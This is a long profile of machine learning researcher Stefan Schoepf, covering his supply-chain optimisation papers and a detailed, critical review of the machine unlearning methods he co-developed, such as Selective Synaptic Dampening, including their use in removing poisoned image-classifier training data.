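# Stefan Schoepf: from supply-chain AI to machine unlearning

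## Education, consulting and supply-chain research

Stefan Schoepf (also written Schöpf) is a machine learning researcher who began a doctorate at the University of Cambridge and became known for methods that make trained models forget data. ML Anthology's *Schoepf, Stefan* lists papers on that subject at two large AI conferences, AAAI in 2024 and ICLR in 2026. He did placements at IBM Research and Google DeepMind during his doctorate. His first papers were about supply chains, specifically how to load and route trucks and how companies that do not trust one another with their data can still solve a problem together.

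Machine unlearning means removing the influence of chosen training data from a trained model without retraining it from scratch. For example, a company might train a model on all its users' photos so that its app can group pictures by who is in them. If one user closes her account and wants her pictures gone, the company can easily delete the files, but training has already adjusted the model's parameters, the internal numbers that determine its output, to fit her pictures, so the app may still recognise her. Her pictures are the forget set, the training examples whose influence an unlearning method has to remove. Everyone else's pictures are the retain set, on which the model should perform as well as before.

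The company could also retrain from scratch, using only the retain set. This is the usual standard for judging unlearning. Liu (2024), in *Machine Unlearning in 2024*, describes the goal as a model equivalent to the retrained one, or at least one that behaves like it. Retraining works, but repeating it for a large model at every deletion request is expensive. Unlearning methods are meant to produce nearly the same result at lower cost, but they can leave traces of the forget set or damage what the model learned from the retain set.

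### Before the doctorate

Public information about Schoepf's earlier years comes from a few short, nearly identical profiles on Cambridge websites. His profile at the Institute for Manufacturing, part of the university's engineering department, lists a master's degree in Management, Technology and Economics from ETH Zürich, the Swiss technical university. During that degree he spent time at Alexandra Brintrup's Supply Chain AI Lab in Cambridge, where he worked on reinforcement learning for combinatorial optimisation, which involves choosing the best arrangement from a finite but enormous number. He later returned to the lab for his doctorate.

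Before his doctorate, he worked in strategy consulting at the Boston Consulting Group in Zürich and co-founded a "deep tech" startup, meaning a company that builds on new science or engineering. The European Space Agency's business incubator funded the startup. The profiles give no dates for the consulting or the startup and leave open which came first. They also omit the startup's name and any degree before the master's, and web searches do not turn these up either. The startup's country and product cannot be inferred from the incubator's funding, because the incubator works through national centres, including an Austrian one managed by Science Park Graz, and accepts companies from fields such as mobility, agriculture and health as well as ones that build for the space market.

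### The lab and the doctorate

Brintrup's lab is part of the Distributed Information and Automation Laboratory (DIAL), according to the University of Cambridge engineering department's profile page, *Stefan Schöpf*. DIAL is a research group in the Institute for Manufacturing. Schoepf therefore studied for a doctorate among engineers who work on factories and logistics, rather than the computer scientists who do most work on unlearning.

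The Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC), a British public funder, funded the research through a doctoral training partnership, a grant that a university distributes among its doctoral students. The consulting firm Accenture and the Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science and AI, also supported the research. No start date is public, but Schoepf was in the lab by mid-2023, when papers began to appear with the lab as his affiliation.

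According to the engineering profile, Schoepf planned a thesis combining digital twins (computer models that mirror a real supply chain), process mining (reconstructing from recorded data how a process actually runs) and multi-agent reinforcement learning to find out which processes in one company depend on those in another. Software would then negotiate changes to make the whole chain more resilient. The Cambridge Centre for Data-Driven Discovery's profile, *Mr Stefan Schoepf*, divides the project into three problems for agents that each represent a company: finding relevant information while keeping data private, removing outdated information, and giving other agents a reason to cooperate. Unlearning belongs to the second problem, and the supply-chain papers deal with the other two.

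### Routing trucks and packing them

In *Unlocking Carbon Reduction Potential with Reinforcement Learning*, Schoepf, Mak and colleagues (2023) note that heavy goods vehicles produce 4.75% of the United Kingdom's greenhouse gas emissions and run only about 60% full. Carriers could fill their trucks better by swapping packages so that each carries those near its own route. To know which swaps are worth making, they have to work out both the order in which the trucks visit customers and how the boxes fit into each truck. These problems have to be solved together, because the boxes for a short route may not fit and a well-packed truck may have to make a long detour.

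Operations researchers call this combination the three-dimensional loading capacitated vehicle routing problem. The standard version, which dates from 2006, requires every route to start and end at the depot and one truck to serve each customer in a single visit. Solid boxes may not stand on fragile ones, each box needs enough support beneath it, and the driver must be able to unload the boxes for each stop without moving any others.

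Existing solvers use hand-made rules to improve a solution bit by bit until it is close to the best one, and they must start again for every new set of orders. One established solver takes around 10 seconds for 15 destinations and over 2,000 seconds for 100. Logistics firms therefore divide the map into regions and optimise each one separately, so they miss any savings from routes that cross a boundary.

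Schoepf and colleagues do the slow computation before orders arrive, by training a neural network with reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which actions lower a cost. Here each action is the choice of the next package to load, and since every package has an address, the sequence of choices also fixes the route. The network's encoder takes in the positions of the depot and the customers and the size, weight and fragility of every package. Its decoder combines this with the current state (the last stop, the truck's remaining weight capacity, and a height map of the cargo space with a minus sign on fragile surfaces) to rank the packages not yet loaded.

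A fixed rule, rather than the network, places the chosen package as far back, as far right and as low in the truck as it can go, in whichever rotation wastes the least space. If the top-ranked package does not fit, the program tries the next one. Training minimizes the distance driven (scaled so that spread-out and compact maps are comparable) plus a penalty for packages left behind. Without the penalty, the agent would learn to load nothing and stay at the depot.

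After training, each choice takes one pass through the network and a check that the package fits. Computing time rose roughly linearly with the number of destinations (R² = 0.91). The routes were on average 3.83% longer than those from a 2017 method by Mahvash and colleagues and 7.65% longer than those from a 2015 method by Zhang and colleagues. They were 8.10% longer than those from a 2022 method, but that figure averages the gaps on individual test problems, while the other two compare average distances. Comparing average distances for the 2022 method gives 7.9%.

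I would not lean hard on any of these gaps.

They come from the best of four training runs on the two smallest of the 27 standard test problems, because training for larger ones would have taken too long. Averaged over all four runs, the routes were about 8% longer than those of Mahvash and colleagues and 12% longer than those of Zhang and colleagues. Schoepf and colleagues also shifted and mirrored the test maps. This should make no difference to an ideal model, but the route lengths changed, and a few routes left packages behind. On larger problems, they measured computing time but reported no comparison of route lengths. The favourable scaling is therefore the firmer result, and it is still unknown whether the model would find the savings across regions that motivated it.

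The paper probably grew out of the master's stay in Cambridge, although the team does not state this in the text. Its topic matches the one listed for the stay in the profiles. The co-authors come from Brintrup's lab and from the ETH department that shares its name with Schoepf's degree, and the training ran on ETH's computing cluster. The team cites web pages it accessed in July and August 2021, but also work from 2022, so it must have kept revising the paper after that summer.

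### Companies that keep their data to themselves

Swapping packages requires companies that are willing to cooperate, and companies guard their data. In *Identifying contributors to supply chain outcomes in a multi-echelon setting*, Schoepf, Foster and Brintrup (2023) examined this problem for a manufacturer whose product varies in quality, where the cause may lie with a supplier's supplier. The usual approach is to pool all the companies' data, train a model to predict quality, and apply SHAP, a technique from cooperative game theory that divides a prediction among its inputs. This is impossible when suppliers won't share their machine settings.

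In the alternative that the three propose, the data stay where they are. The manufacturer sends its suppliers a list of part numbers with a quality score for each. Every supplier trains ten small neural networks to predict the score from its own readings, and each network outputs a prediction μ together with a variance σ², an estimate of how far off the prediction may be. From these the supplier computes one number:

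total uncertainty ≈ (1/M) Σ (μ̄ − μₘ)² + (1/M) Σ σₘ²

M is the number of networks and μ̄ is the average of their predictions. The first term measures how much the networks disagree, and the second measures how much noise they estimate in the data. The manufacturer receives only the total. If it is low, the supplier's readings predict quality well, and its process probably has a large influence on the outcome. The manufacturer ranks the suppliers by this total and includes a model trained on pure noise as a baseline for no influence. The procedure still works if a supplier declines to take part.

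Production data that span several companies are not public, so the three used measurements from a single production line in Detroit and treated each process step as a company. The ranking agreed with that of SHAP on the pooled data, and both methods put the same company first, although three companies in the middle overlapped too much for a clear order. Tests on public datasets about diabetes and wine quality gave comparable results. This is good evidence that the method can keep data private and still produce rankings similar to SHAP's. It is weaker evidence about what causes quality problems, since both methods measure how well data predict quality, and a good predictor need not be a cause. Schoepf and colleagues acknowledge a related limitation, which is that the method does not account for correlations between features in different companies. A supplier could therefore look like a contributor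 only because its readings correlate with another's.

Schoepf is the first of the three authors. The journal version came out in *IEEE Transactions on Industrial Informatics* in December 2024, according to the bibliography page *Stefan Schoepf*. The page also lists three other papers on multi-agent logistics and supply chains, two from 2023 and one from 2025.

Jannelli, Schöpf and colleagues (2024), in *Agentic LLMs in the Supply Chain*, explored whether large language models could negotiate agreements between companies in a supply chain. These companies constantly have to settle inventory levels and delivery times. When each decides alone, they risk the bullwhip effect, in which small changes in consumer demand grow into large swings in stock and production further up the chain. For example, a shop whose sales rise slightly orders a little extra to be safe, its wholesaler adds a margin of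 its own, and the factory's orders rise by much more than the shop's sales did. People normally prevent this by conferring, which takes time and money. In the paper, language-model agents represent the companies and negotiate towards a consensus. The team tested them on inventory management and still saw a need for a human in the loop. Schoepf is the second of five authors, after Valeria Jannelli, who had affiliations with both ETH Zürich and Cambridge. The journal version, Jannelli, Schöpf and colleagues (2025), *Agentic LLMs in the supply chain*, appeared in the *International Journal of Production Research* in December 2025.

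## The move into machine unlearning

The thesis plan on Schoepf's profile at the University of Cambridge engineering department does not mention unlearning, but his profiles at the Cambridge Centre for Data-Driven Discovery and the Institute for Manufacturing both give his focus as "cooperative AI and machine unlearning". None of the profiles is dated, but the engineering one is probably the oldest because it describes only the supply-chain work that he did first.

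In the supply-chain project, the role of unlearning was to remove outdated information. The Centre's profile gives two examples of how this information arises. A supplier may leave the system, or the data may drift, meaning that conditions change until old records no longer describe them. Suppose a manufacturer predicts delivery times with a model trained on records from forty suppliers. If one supplier leaves, its records still affect the predictions for the other thirty-nine. If another moves its factory, its old delivery times become misleading. In both cases, the manufacturer wants the model it would have had without those records.

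Schoepf shared this research programme with the lab. The Institute for Manufacturing's *Digital Twins for Supply Chains* describes ChattyTwins, a project the Alan Turing Institute sponsored, and lists the same three research questions in almost the same words. Schoepf's first unlearning paper has the same three authors and the same four funding sources as the paper on tracing quality problems to suppliers. Schoepf and colleagues sent the supplier paper to a journal on 2 June 2023, and the unlearning paper followed in August.

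Unlearning therefore began as one part of a supply-chain project. No public statement by Schoepf explains why it outgrew the project. The August paper does not mention supply chains, and its experiments use photographs. Its stated reasons for unlearning are privacy law, such as the right to deletion under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, and the need to remove harmful, manipulated or outdated information. One guess is that the three researchers found that a general method would interest far more people than one for suppliers.

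### Selective Synaptic Dampening

*Fast Machine Unlearning Without Retraining Through Selective Synaptic Dampening* (Foster, Schoepf and Brintrup, 2023) introduced the unlearning method SSD. Foster and Schoepf contributed equally. The conference version appeared at AAAI in March 2024.

The best unlearning methods at the time gave the model some extra training on the retain set to repair the damage from forgetting. This worked well, but a company had to keep all its training data. Fisher forgetting, which Golatkar, Achille and Soatto proposed in 2020, avoids the extra training by adding noise to the model's parameters, with more noise for parameters that matter more to the forget set. But it changes the whole model, and in tests by Foster and colleagues it was slower than retraining from scratch and ruined the model's accuracy.

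SSD changes far fewer parameters. It relies on earlier findings that neural networks memorise some of their training examples and that some parameters become highly specialised. In a model trained on photographs, many parameters help detect that a picture contains a person, while a few may mainly help identify one particular person. If an algorithm can find those few, it can shrink them and leave the rest unchanged.

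First, SSD measures parameter importance. For each training example, it computes how much the log-probability that the model gives to the correct label would change if one parameter moved slightly. It squares this number and averages over the examples:

Fᵢ = average of (∂ log p(y | x) / ∂θᵢ)²

Here θᵢ is the parameter, x is an input and y is its label. These averages form the diagonal of the Fisher information matrix. Once training has brought the loss close to its minimum, each average approximates how sharply the loss curves upward when its parameter moves. Calculating the averages requires only first derivatives, which take much less computation than second derivatives. SSD computes the importance of every parameter twice, once over all the training data and once over the forget set.

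It then selects each parameter that meets the condition

Fᵢ(forget set) > α × Fᵢ(all data)

and multiplies it by

β = min(λ × Fᵢ(all data) / Fᵢ(forget set), 1)

The user chooses α, which sets how specialised a parameter must be before SSD changes it, and λ, which sets how strongly SSD shrinks it. With α = 10 and λ = 1, SSD shrinks a parameter with an importance of 50 to the forget set and 2 to all the data, since 50 is more than 10 × 2 = 20. Its β is 2/50 = 0.04, so a weight of 0.5 becomes 0.02. A parameter with importances of 12 and 2 keeps its value, since 12 is less than 20.

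Foster and colleagues preferred shrinking parameters to setting them to zero because a parameter just over the threshold should not be treated the same as one far above it. With their settings, though, the two methods differ little. Every selected parameter has a β below λ/α, which is 0.1 in the example, so each one loses more than nine tenths of its value. For their face-recognition test, they set α to 50 and λ to 0.1, which puts β below 0.002 and shrinks the selected parameters almost to zero.

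SSD uses all the data for the comparison, instead of the retain set alone, so that it doesn't have to recalculate importance for every request. The company can calculate importance over all the data once, store the result and discard the training data. When the forget set is small, the result is nearly the same as importance over the retain set. In one test, calculating it in advance cut SSD's own computing time by about 84%.

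### The rocket test

In the best-known of the 2023 experiments, Foster and colleagues removed the class "rocket" from ResNet18, an image classifier with 11 million parameters. They had trained it on CIFAR-100, a standard collection of small pictures in 100 classes.

| | Original model | After SSD | Retrained from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on the other classes | 76.27% | 74.54% | 72.83% |
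| Accuracy on rockets | 80.90% | 0% | 0% |
| Membership inference | 93.40% | 2.20% | 1.04% |
| Time | – | about 120 s | 1,805 s |

SSD changed only 1.7% of the parameters. On the same task, Fisher forgetting took 28,744 seconds (nearly eight hours), and the resulting model's accuracy on the other classes was 1.18%, roughly that of random guessing.

The third row comes from a membership inference attack, which uses a model's outputs to infer whether an example was in its training data. Models tend to make more confident predictions on examples from their training data than on new ones. The attacker can therefore train a simple classifier on the outputs for pictures known to be in the training data and pictures known to be new, then apply it to the forget set. The percentage is the share of the forget set that the classifier labels as training data.

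A good unlearning method should bring the membership score close to the retrained model's, which may be well above zero. Foster and colleagues borrow an example from earlier work, in which a model that recognises other aircraft labels a Boeing as a mushroom. A model that had never seen a Boeing would not make that mistake, so an attacker can tell that someone removed the Boeing. Researchers call this the Streisand effect. It matters most when the retain set resembles the forget set. When Foster and colleagues removed pictures of the sea from a model that had learned them as part of a broader class, the retrained ResNet18 still had a membership score of 52.09%. SSD lowered the score to 21.80%, which is too low, though two rival methods lowered it further, to 4.45% and zero. On a larger model, a Vision Transformer with 85 million parameters, SSD's score was too high, at 82.20% against 65.96%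 for the retrained model.

The rocket result is strong, but it looks somewhat better than SSD's typical performance for two reasons. Foster and colleagues tuned α and λ on only two classes, one of which was rocket. The fifteenfold speedup also depends on how long retraining takes. On CIFAR-20, which groups the same pictures into 20 broader classes, SSD took about as long as before, but retraining to remove a class of vehicles took only 441 seconds.

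They also tested removing 100 random pictures from CIFAR-10, a collection with ten classes. SSD's membership score was 72.65%, close to the retrained model's 74.22%. But the original model already scored 75.78%, so a method that did nothing would also have come close.

The face-recognition test most closely resembles the photo app that has to forget one user. In each of five runs, SSD removed one person from a model trained on 17,534 pictures of 105 celebrities. Accuracy on the removed person fell to zero, while accuracy on everyone else barely changed from 98.5%. The membership score was 1.11%, compared with zero for retraining.

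Foster and colleagues state several limits of SSD. Like every method they compare it with, it offers no mathematical guarantee that it has removed an example. Users must find suitable values for α and λ, and poor ones can badly damage the model. Even with good values, each request removes a little more of the network, and SSD has no repair step, so performance on the retain set must eventually suffer. They also leave open how to forget large amounts of data, noting that experiments in the field rarely go beyond 5–10% of the training set.

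### How SSD performs in 2026

Researchers still use SSD as a baseline three years later. *On the Limits of Observability for Evaluating Coverage in Machine Unlearning* (2026) uses the original settings for ResNet18 (a threshold of ten and a dampening coefficient of one). Speed remains SSD's clearest advantage. In *Machine Unlearning under Retain-Forget Entanglement* (2026), it took 2.5 minutes, less than any other method compared, while retraining took 70.1 minutes.

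In *UnAct*, Muizz, Rafiq and colleagues (2026) tested SSD more thoroughly, comparing it with their own method, which weakens the parts of a network that respond most strongly to the forget set. For each method, they added up the gaps between its accuracy and the retrained model's on the retained and forgotten classes. With ResNet18 and every picture of the class to be forgotten, SSD's total gap was 0.29 points on CIFAR-10, 0.27 on CIFAR-20 and 0.50 on CIFAR-100. This confirms the main finding of 2023 on classes that SSD's inventors did not choose.

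SSD did much worse when Muizz and colleagues supplied only a few pictures but still tried to make the model forget the whole class. With five pictures on CIFAR-10, SSD was 89.85 points from retraining, against 0.21 for UnAct. For one class, SSD reduced accuracy on the retained classes by 85 points. Its rule does not limit how many parameters it selects, and five pictures give a poor estimate of their importance. Choosing a new α for each number of pictures, with the retrained model as a guide, still left a gap of 87.5 points. A user who wants the model to forget only those five pictures has a different aim from the one in this test, but would hardly accept such a loss of accuracy either.

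On a Vision Transformer trained on CIFAR-10, SSD was 33.74 points from retraining even with the full class. It left one class largely recognisable, and when it removed another, accuracy on the other classes fell to 9.57%. Foster and colleagues had reported good results with SSD on the same type of model for CIFAR-20 and CIFAR-100, so SSD's performance on transformers seems to depend heavily on the data and settings.

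Repeated unlearning requests caused a problem that the 2023 paper had not predicted. When Muizz and colleagues used SSD to remove five classes from ResNet18 one after another, accuracy on the retained classes of CIFAR-20 stayed at 85.7%, about the level of the original model. But on both CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-20, the model still recognized, or had come to recognize again, the removed classes more than half the time. UnAct kept them forgotten but lowered accuracy on the retained classes of CIFAR-20, and SSD was the better choice on CIFAR-100.

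Perhaps the most important result is that, for every method in the comparison, a simple classifier that Muizz and colleagues trained on the features in the network's second-to-last layer could pick out the forgotten class almost perfectly. A little further training on a handful of the forgotten pictures also restored much of the class after both SSD and UnAct. Simply blocking the model from giving the forgotten class as an answer matched retraining about as closely as either method did. A model with 0% accuracy on rockets has therefore stopped answering "rocket", but it may still retain much of what it learned about them. This is a serious problem for someone who wants her face removed from a model that others can download and inspect.

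Muizz and colleagues have an interest in their own method's success, and they trained each network with only one random seed. Still, they gave SSD more information than UnAct, and they report the cases where SSD did better. *Spectral Saliency for Machine Unlearning* (2026) also raises doubts about SSD on random pictures, the test that revealed little in 2023. It lists SSD among several methods that left accuracy on the forget set too high compared with retraining.

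### Adaptive SSD and the return to supply chains

Schoepf returned to industrial problems in February 2024 with *Parameter-tuning-free data entry error unlearning with adaptive selective synaptic dampening* (Schoepf, Foster and Brintrup, 2024), which uses unlearning to repair models trained on mislabelled data. People in supply-chain management often type data into Excel sheets by hand and make mistakes. If a company knows the correct label, it can edit the model to give the right answer. Often it knows only that an entry is wrong, so the best it can do is remove that entry's influence.

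Many unlearning methods are unsuitable for this because they deliberately teach the model wrong answers about the forget set. Schoepf and colleagues cite a method that removed the class "cat" from an image classifier, which raised the model's chance of labelling a cat as a ship from 0.3% to 11.4%. In the supply-chain case, an order arrived early but a clerk recorded it as on time. The order is real and similar ones will come in, so a method that pushes the model towards "late" replaces one error with another. SSD avoids this because it does not train on false labels.

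SSD still needed a suitable α, which varied from task to task. For the rocket class in CIFAR-100, values between about 10 and 80 worked. When the same pictures were part of a broader class in CIFAR-20, only values between about 5 and 25 did. With the standard value of 10, removing the class "baby" from the CIFAR-100 model cut its accuracy on the other classes from 76.38% to 44.05%. A company that relied on the standard setting could badly damage its model without warning. The other setting, λ, hardly mattered unless it was zero, so the new version, adaptive SSD, fixes it at 1.

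Adaptive SSD sets the threshold by ranking. It divides each parameter's importance to the forget set by its importance to all the data, sorts the parameters by this ratio and takes the cutoff at percentile p:

p = 100 − log(1 + 100 × size of forget set / size of full dataset)

With the natural logarithm, a forget set of 1% of the data gives p = 99.31, so adaptive SSD shrinks the top 0.69% of parameters. At 10% of the data it shrinks the top 2.40%, so ten times as much data leads to only about three and a half times as many changes. The reasoning is that similar examples share parameters, so forgetting all the rockets together takes fewer changes than the total for forgetting each one separately. The logarithm also reflects earlier research suggesting that in most datasets a few kinds of example are common and a great many are rare. These arguments make the formula plausible, but Schoepf and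 colleagues offer no guarantee that it picks a good threshold.

The ranking limits the number of changes, which ordinary SSD does not. With five pictures out of 50,000, adaptive SSD would shrink only about 1,100 of ResNet18's 11 million parameters. That might have prevented the collapses that Muizz and colleagues observed, although such a small change might also fail to remove a class. They cite adaptive SSD but omit it from their main comparison.

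On the "baby" class, adaptive SSD kept accuracy on the other classes at 76.10%. Elsewhere it sometimes forgot too much. After adaptive SSD was used to make a CIFAR-20 ResNet18 forget the sea pictures, the model recognised 34.20% of them, compared with 91.47% for a retrained model and 75.35% after ordinary SSD. Schoepf and colleagues describe this as stronger unlearning, but it is a worse result by the standard of the 2023 paper, which was closeness to the retrained model.

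For the supply-chain test they used public data from an e-commerce company that sells clothing, sports goods and electronics. Small neural networks had to predict whether an order would arrive early, on time or late. Schoepf and colleagues gave between 0.25% and 10% of the training orders wrong labels at random, trained the networks, and then had adaptive SSD unlearn those orders. They repeated this 100 times for each error rate and network size, and measured accuracy on the most recent fifth of the orders, which they had kept out of training. They also tried fine-tuning, here one more round of training on the correctly labelled orders. The average accuracies for the largest network, with five layers of 250 neurons, were:

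| Wrong labels | Trained with errors | Fine-tuned | Adaptive SSD | Retrained from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25% | 85.95% | 85.94% | 85.98% | 86.19% |
| 1% | 86.00% | 86.21% | 86.61% | 86.77% |
| 2.5% | 86.18% | 86.11% | 87.10% | 86.48% |
| 5% | 86.39% | 86.34% | 86.86% | 86.64% |
| 7.5% | 86.51% | 86.60% | 85.36% | 86.85% |
| 10% | 86.56% | 86.54% | 82.53% | 86.73% |

Adaptive SSD beat fine-tuning at every error rate up to 5% wrong labels, and it also beat retraining at 2.5% and 5%. The gains were below one percentage point. At 1%, the largest network gained 0.61 points and the smallest 0.12, which fits the idea that a larger network has more capacity to memorise errors. Above 5%, the largest network lost accuracy because adaptive SSD had to change many parameters and had no repair step. Schoepf and colleagues suggest that a company with so many errors should fix its data collection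 first.

Oddly, the first column of results shows that the untreated network did better when more orders had wrong labels. The same happened with the two smaller networks. Random errors seem to have made the networks slightly more robust, a possibility that Schoepf and colleagues raise to explain why unlearning sometimes beat retraining. But the wrong labels therefore did little net harm here, so some of adaptive SSD's gain may have come from something other than removing errors. The test was also easier than most real cases in one respect, because adaptive SSD received a complete list of the wrong entries, whereas a company checking old spreadsheets would probably find only some of them.

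## The collaboration with Jack Foster

Jack Foster trained in robotics before working on unlearning. He studied computer science at Keele and robotics at Birmingham, and in 2020 he joined a doctoral training centre for agricultural robotics, according to AgriFoRwArdS CDT's *Jack Foster*. His doctoral project, supervised by Brintrup with Dyson Farming as partner, was at first about crops. Sensors on small patches of a farm would learn what each patch needed and learn from one another.

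By 2023 the project was called "Overcoming Spatio-Temporal Variance in Deep Knowledge Graph Reasoning Tasks", and its main example was the global food trade. Foster explains in the University of Cambridge's *Jack Foster accepted into the Turing Enrichment Scheme* that organisations have access to different data that keep changing. Models therefore need ways to teach each other and to forget outdated information. Schoepf's supply-chain project involved much the same problems, so the two students had an obvious reason to work together, though neither has said publicly how the collaboration began. The scheme gave Foster a placement at the Alan Turing Institute from October 2023. An undated profile, the University of Cambridge's *Jack Foster*, still lists him as a research student, and searches found no completed thesis or later job.

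After the supplier paper, SSD and adaptive SSD, the two worked on three more unlearning methods. They adapted SSD to unlabelled data in *Loss-Free Machine Unlearning* (Foster, Schoepf and Brintrup, 2024). With two computer scientists, they designed a method that needs only the trained model and the forget set, which they presented in *Zero-Shot Machine Unlearning at Scale via Lipschitz Regularization* (Foster, Fogarty and colleagues, 2024). Finally, *Potion* (Schoepf, Foster and Brintrup, 2024) is about models that an attacker has poisoned. Each method lets its user do without something:

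| Method | Publication | First author | What the user can do without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking of suppliers | *IEEE Transactions on Industrial Informatics*, 2024 | Schoepf | Pooling the companies' data |
| SSD | AAAI, 2024 | Foster | Extra training after forgetting |
| Adaptive SSD | Preprint, 2024 | Schoepf | Choosing α by hand |
| Loss-Free SSD | ICLR Tiny Papers, 2024 | Foster | Labels |
| Zero-shot unlearning | *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*, 2025 | Foster | All training data outside the forget set |
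| Potion | *Data-centric Machine Learning Research*, 2024 | Schoepf | A complete list of the poisoned data |

Schoepf is the first author of the papers on tracing quality problems and repairing models trained on bad data, and Foster is the first author of the other three. SSD and Loss-Free SSD have the same note of equal contribution, and Schoepf is the third author of the zero-shot paper. The author order and these notes don't show who had which idea or ran which experiment. ML Anthology's *Foster, Jack* page also lists *Learning to Forget Using Hypernetworks*, a 2024 NeurIPS workshop paper by Jose Miguel Lara Rangel and four others, including Schoepf and Foster.

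### Forgetting without labels

SSD measures a parameter's importance by how strongly it affects the probability of the correct label, so it needs that label. Foster and colleagues describe two situations in which a company may not have it. The company may hold a catalogue of copyrighted pictures and want to remove their influence as a precaution, without knowing whether they were in the training data. Or it may have trained its model partly on labels that another model predicted, and not want to rely on those predictions again.

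Loss-Free SSD measures how strongly a parameter affects the model's whole output, whether the output is right or wrong:

Ωᵢ = average of |∂ ‖f(x)‖² / ∂θᵢ|

Here f(x) is the list of numbers the model outputs for a picture x, and ‖f(x)‖² is the sum of their squares. With 100 classes, measuring the effect on every output separately would take 100 gradient calculations per picture, while using the sum of squares takes one. The rest of the method is the same as in SSD.

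The measure comes from continual learning, another of Foster's subjects, which studies how models can learn new things without losing old ones. Researchers in that field had used it since 2018 to find parameters worth protecting, whereas Loss-Free SSD uses it to find parameters to weaken.

Loss-Free SSD lost little performance by doing without labels. When Foster and colleagues used it to remove rockets from the CIFAR-100 ResNet18, accuracy on the other classes was 75.67%, slightly better than SSD's 74.54%. A Vision Transformer still recognised 36.89% of lamps after SSD, but none after Loss-Free SSD. They also removed lamps from a model that had learned them as part of the broader class of electrical devices. The retrained Vision Transformer still put 34.55% of lamps in the right class. Loss-Free SSD came closer to this, at 24.05%, than SSD did, at 14.58%.

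The user still has to choose α. For rockets, values from 5 to 25 worked well. At α = 1, accuracy on the other classes fell to 16.87%, and at 50 the model still recognised 71.88% of the rockets. The choice is harder for the intended user than for the researchers, because the user has no labels for checking accuracy on the forget set.

### Forgetting with nothing but the forget set

Even SSD and its variants need all the training data once, to calculate parameter importance. A company that never planned for unlearning may have deleted the data or had access to it for only a limited time. It then has only the model and the pictures that the model should forget. Researchers call unlearning under these conditions zero-shot unlearning. Two methods from 2023 addressed it, but they could remove only entire classes.

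Foster and colleagues call their method Just in Time unlearning (JiT). It rests on the idea that a model's response to a memorised picture depends on details of that exact picture, while its general knowledge also works on similar ones. JiT makes several copies of each picture in the forget set, adds random noise to them, and trains the model to respond to the original as it does to the copies. The quantity it minimises is

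ℓ = (1/N) Σ ‖f(x) − f(x + ξⱼ)‖ / ‖ξⱼ‖

where N is the number of copies and ξⱼ is the noise in copy j. Each term is the change in the output divided by the change in the input. A function is Lipschitz continuous if some constant limits this ratio everywhere. JiT lowers the ratio only around the pictures to be forgotten, hence "Lipschitz regularization" in the title. During training it treats the outputs for the noisy copies as fixed, so the response to the original has to move towards them.

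*An Information Theoretic Approach to Machine Unlearning* (Foster, Fogarty and colleagues, 2025) is a revision of the same paper. The two versions share a preprint record and the JiT method, and the later one adds Zack Dugue as an author. The 2025 version derives JiT from the aim of minimising the information a model gains from an example. The team also made its claims more modest, describing JiT as state of the art among zero-shot methods in 2024 and as "competitive" in 2025.

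The revised version shows why. It compares JiT with Boundary Shrinking, a 2023 method that can also work from the forget set alone. In one test, Foster and colleagues removed a person from a face-recognition model, this time a VGG11, an older type of image classifier:

| | Original model | Retrained from scratch | SSD | Boundary Shrinking | JiT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on everyone else | 94.0% | 100.0% | 55.8% | 93.6% | 91.4% |
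| Accuracy on the removed person | 93.9% | 0% | 0% | 79.4% | 1.9% |
| Membership inference | 13.8% | 2.6% | 4.0% | 42.4% | 4.7% |

JiT is clearly the better zero-shot method here. It did far less damage than SSD, although SSD had barely affected accuracy on the other faces when the model was a ResNet18. But a Vision Transformer trained on CIFAR-100 still recognised 51.9% of rockets after JiT, compared with zero after Boundary Shrinking. When rockets were part of a broader class, JiT went too far and reduced accuracy on them to zero, while a retrained model still classified 22.3% correctly.

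JiT ran more than five times as fast as Boundary Shrinking because it processes each picture in the forget set only once. It also scaled to a Vision Transformer with about 300 million parameters trained on ImageNet, a much larger collection of pictures. On that model, it cut accuracy on the forget set from 100% to 10%, while accuracy on the rest fell from 86.0% to 83.6%.

JiT's main weakness is the choice of settings. Foster and colleagues used 250 trial runs per type of task to search for the noise level and learning rate, and they acknowledge that JiT can be sensitive to both. A company with no data outside the forget set would struggle to run such a search, since it could not measure how much each setting damages the model. Foster and colleagues also advise caution with models that use batch normalisation, such as ResNet18, because the output for one picture then depends on the others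 processed with it. JiT does not guarantee forgetting, and they limit their claims to classifiers.

In *Zero-Shot Class Unlearning in CLIP with Synthetic Samples*, other researchers later applied the idea to CLIP, a model that links pictures with text, and replaced the real pictures in the forget set with artificial ones.

### Poison that nobody has found

All these methods assume that the user knows exactly what the model should forget. That is reasonable when a customer asks for her photos to be removed, but much less so for corrupted data, meaning training examples that are mislabelled, faulty or deliberately manipulated. A company that trains on millions of pictures from the web can inspect only a sample, so if it finds 50 manipulated pictures, there may be hundreds more.

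Goel, Prabhu and colleagues (2024), in *Corrective Machine Unlearning*, studied unlearning in this situation. They planted a poison trigger, a pattern in the training data that makes the model give an answer the attacker chose. They turned about three pixels white in the bottom right corner of some training pictures and labelled them as class zero, which in CIFAR-10 is "airplane". A model trained on this data classifies ordinary cats correctly but labels a cat with the white pixels as an airplane. The team then gave each unlearning method between 10% and 100% of the poisoned pictures, a percentage called the discovery rate.

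With 1% of the training data poisoned, retraining from scratch, the usual standard, brought no improvement until about 80% of the poisoned data had been discovered. In CIFAR-10, 1% is 500 of the 50,000 pictures. If the company finds 50 of them and retrains on everything else, the new model learns the trigger from the remaining 450. Even at a discovery rate of 80%, 100 poisoned pictures remain, and a trigger is so easy to learn that a small number is enough. Methods that fine-tune on the retain set have the same problem, because that set contains the undiscovered poison.

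SSD was the exception and largely removed the trigger even when only 10% of the poisoned pictures had been discovered. It does not train on the retain set, so the model does not learn the trigger again. Instead, SSD weakens the parameters that are unusually important to the known poisoned pictures. The undiscovered ones contain the same white pixels, so this disables the trigger for them too. Goel and colleagues found that a few parameters were up to 800 times as important to the poisoned pictures as to the rest.

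However, SSD reduced accuracy on clean pictures by an average of 8.94 points on CIFAR-10 and 3.25 on CIFAR-100 across the discovery rates. It also failed completely in a second test, in which the team swapped the labels of half the cats and dogs. The largest importance ratio in that test was below 200, which suggests that the confusion was spread over many parameters and that SSD had no small group to weaken.

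The poison result also held on PCam, a set of lymph-node scans that a model classifies as showing cancer or not. A method called Scrub, which had done poorly on the other poisoned data, worked there too. Scrub pushes the model away from the wrong label, which on PCam means towards the right one because there are only two labels.

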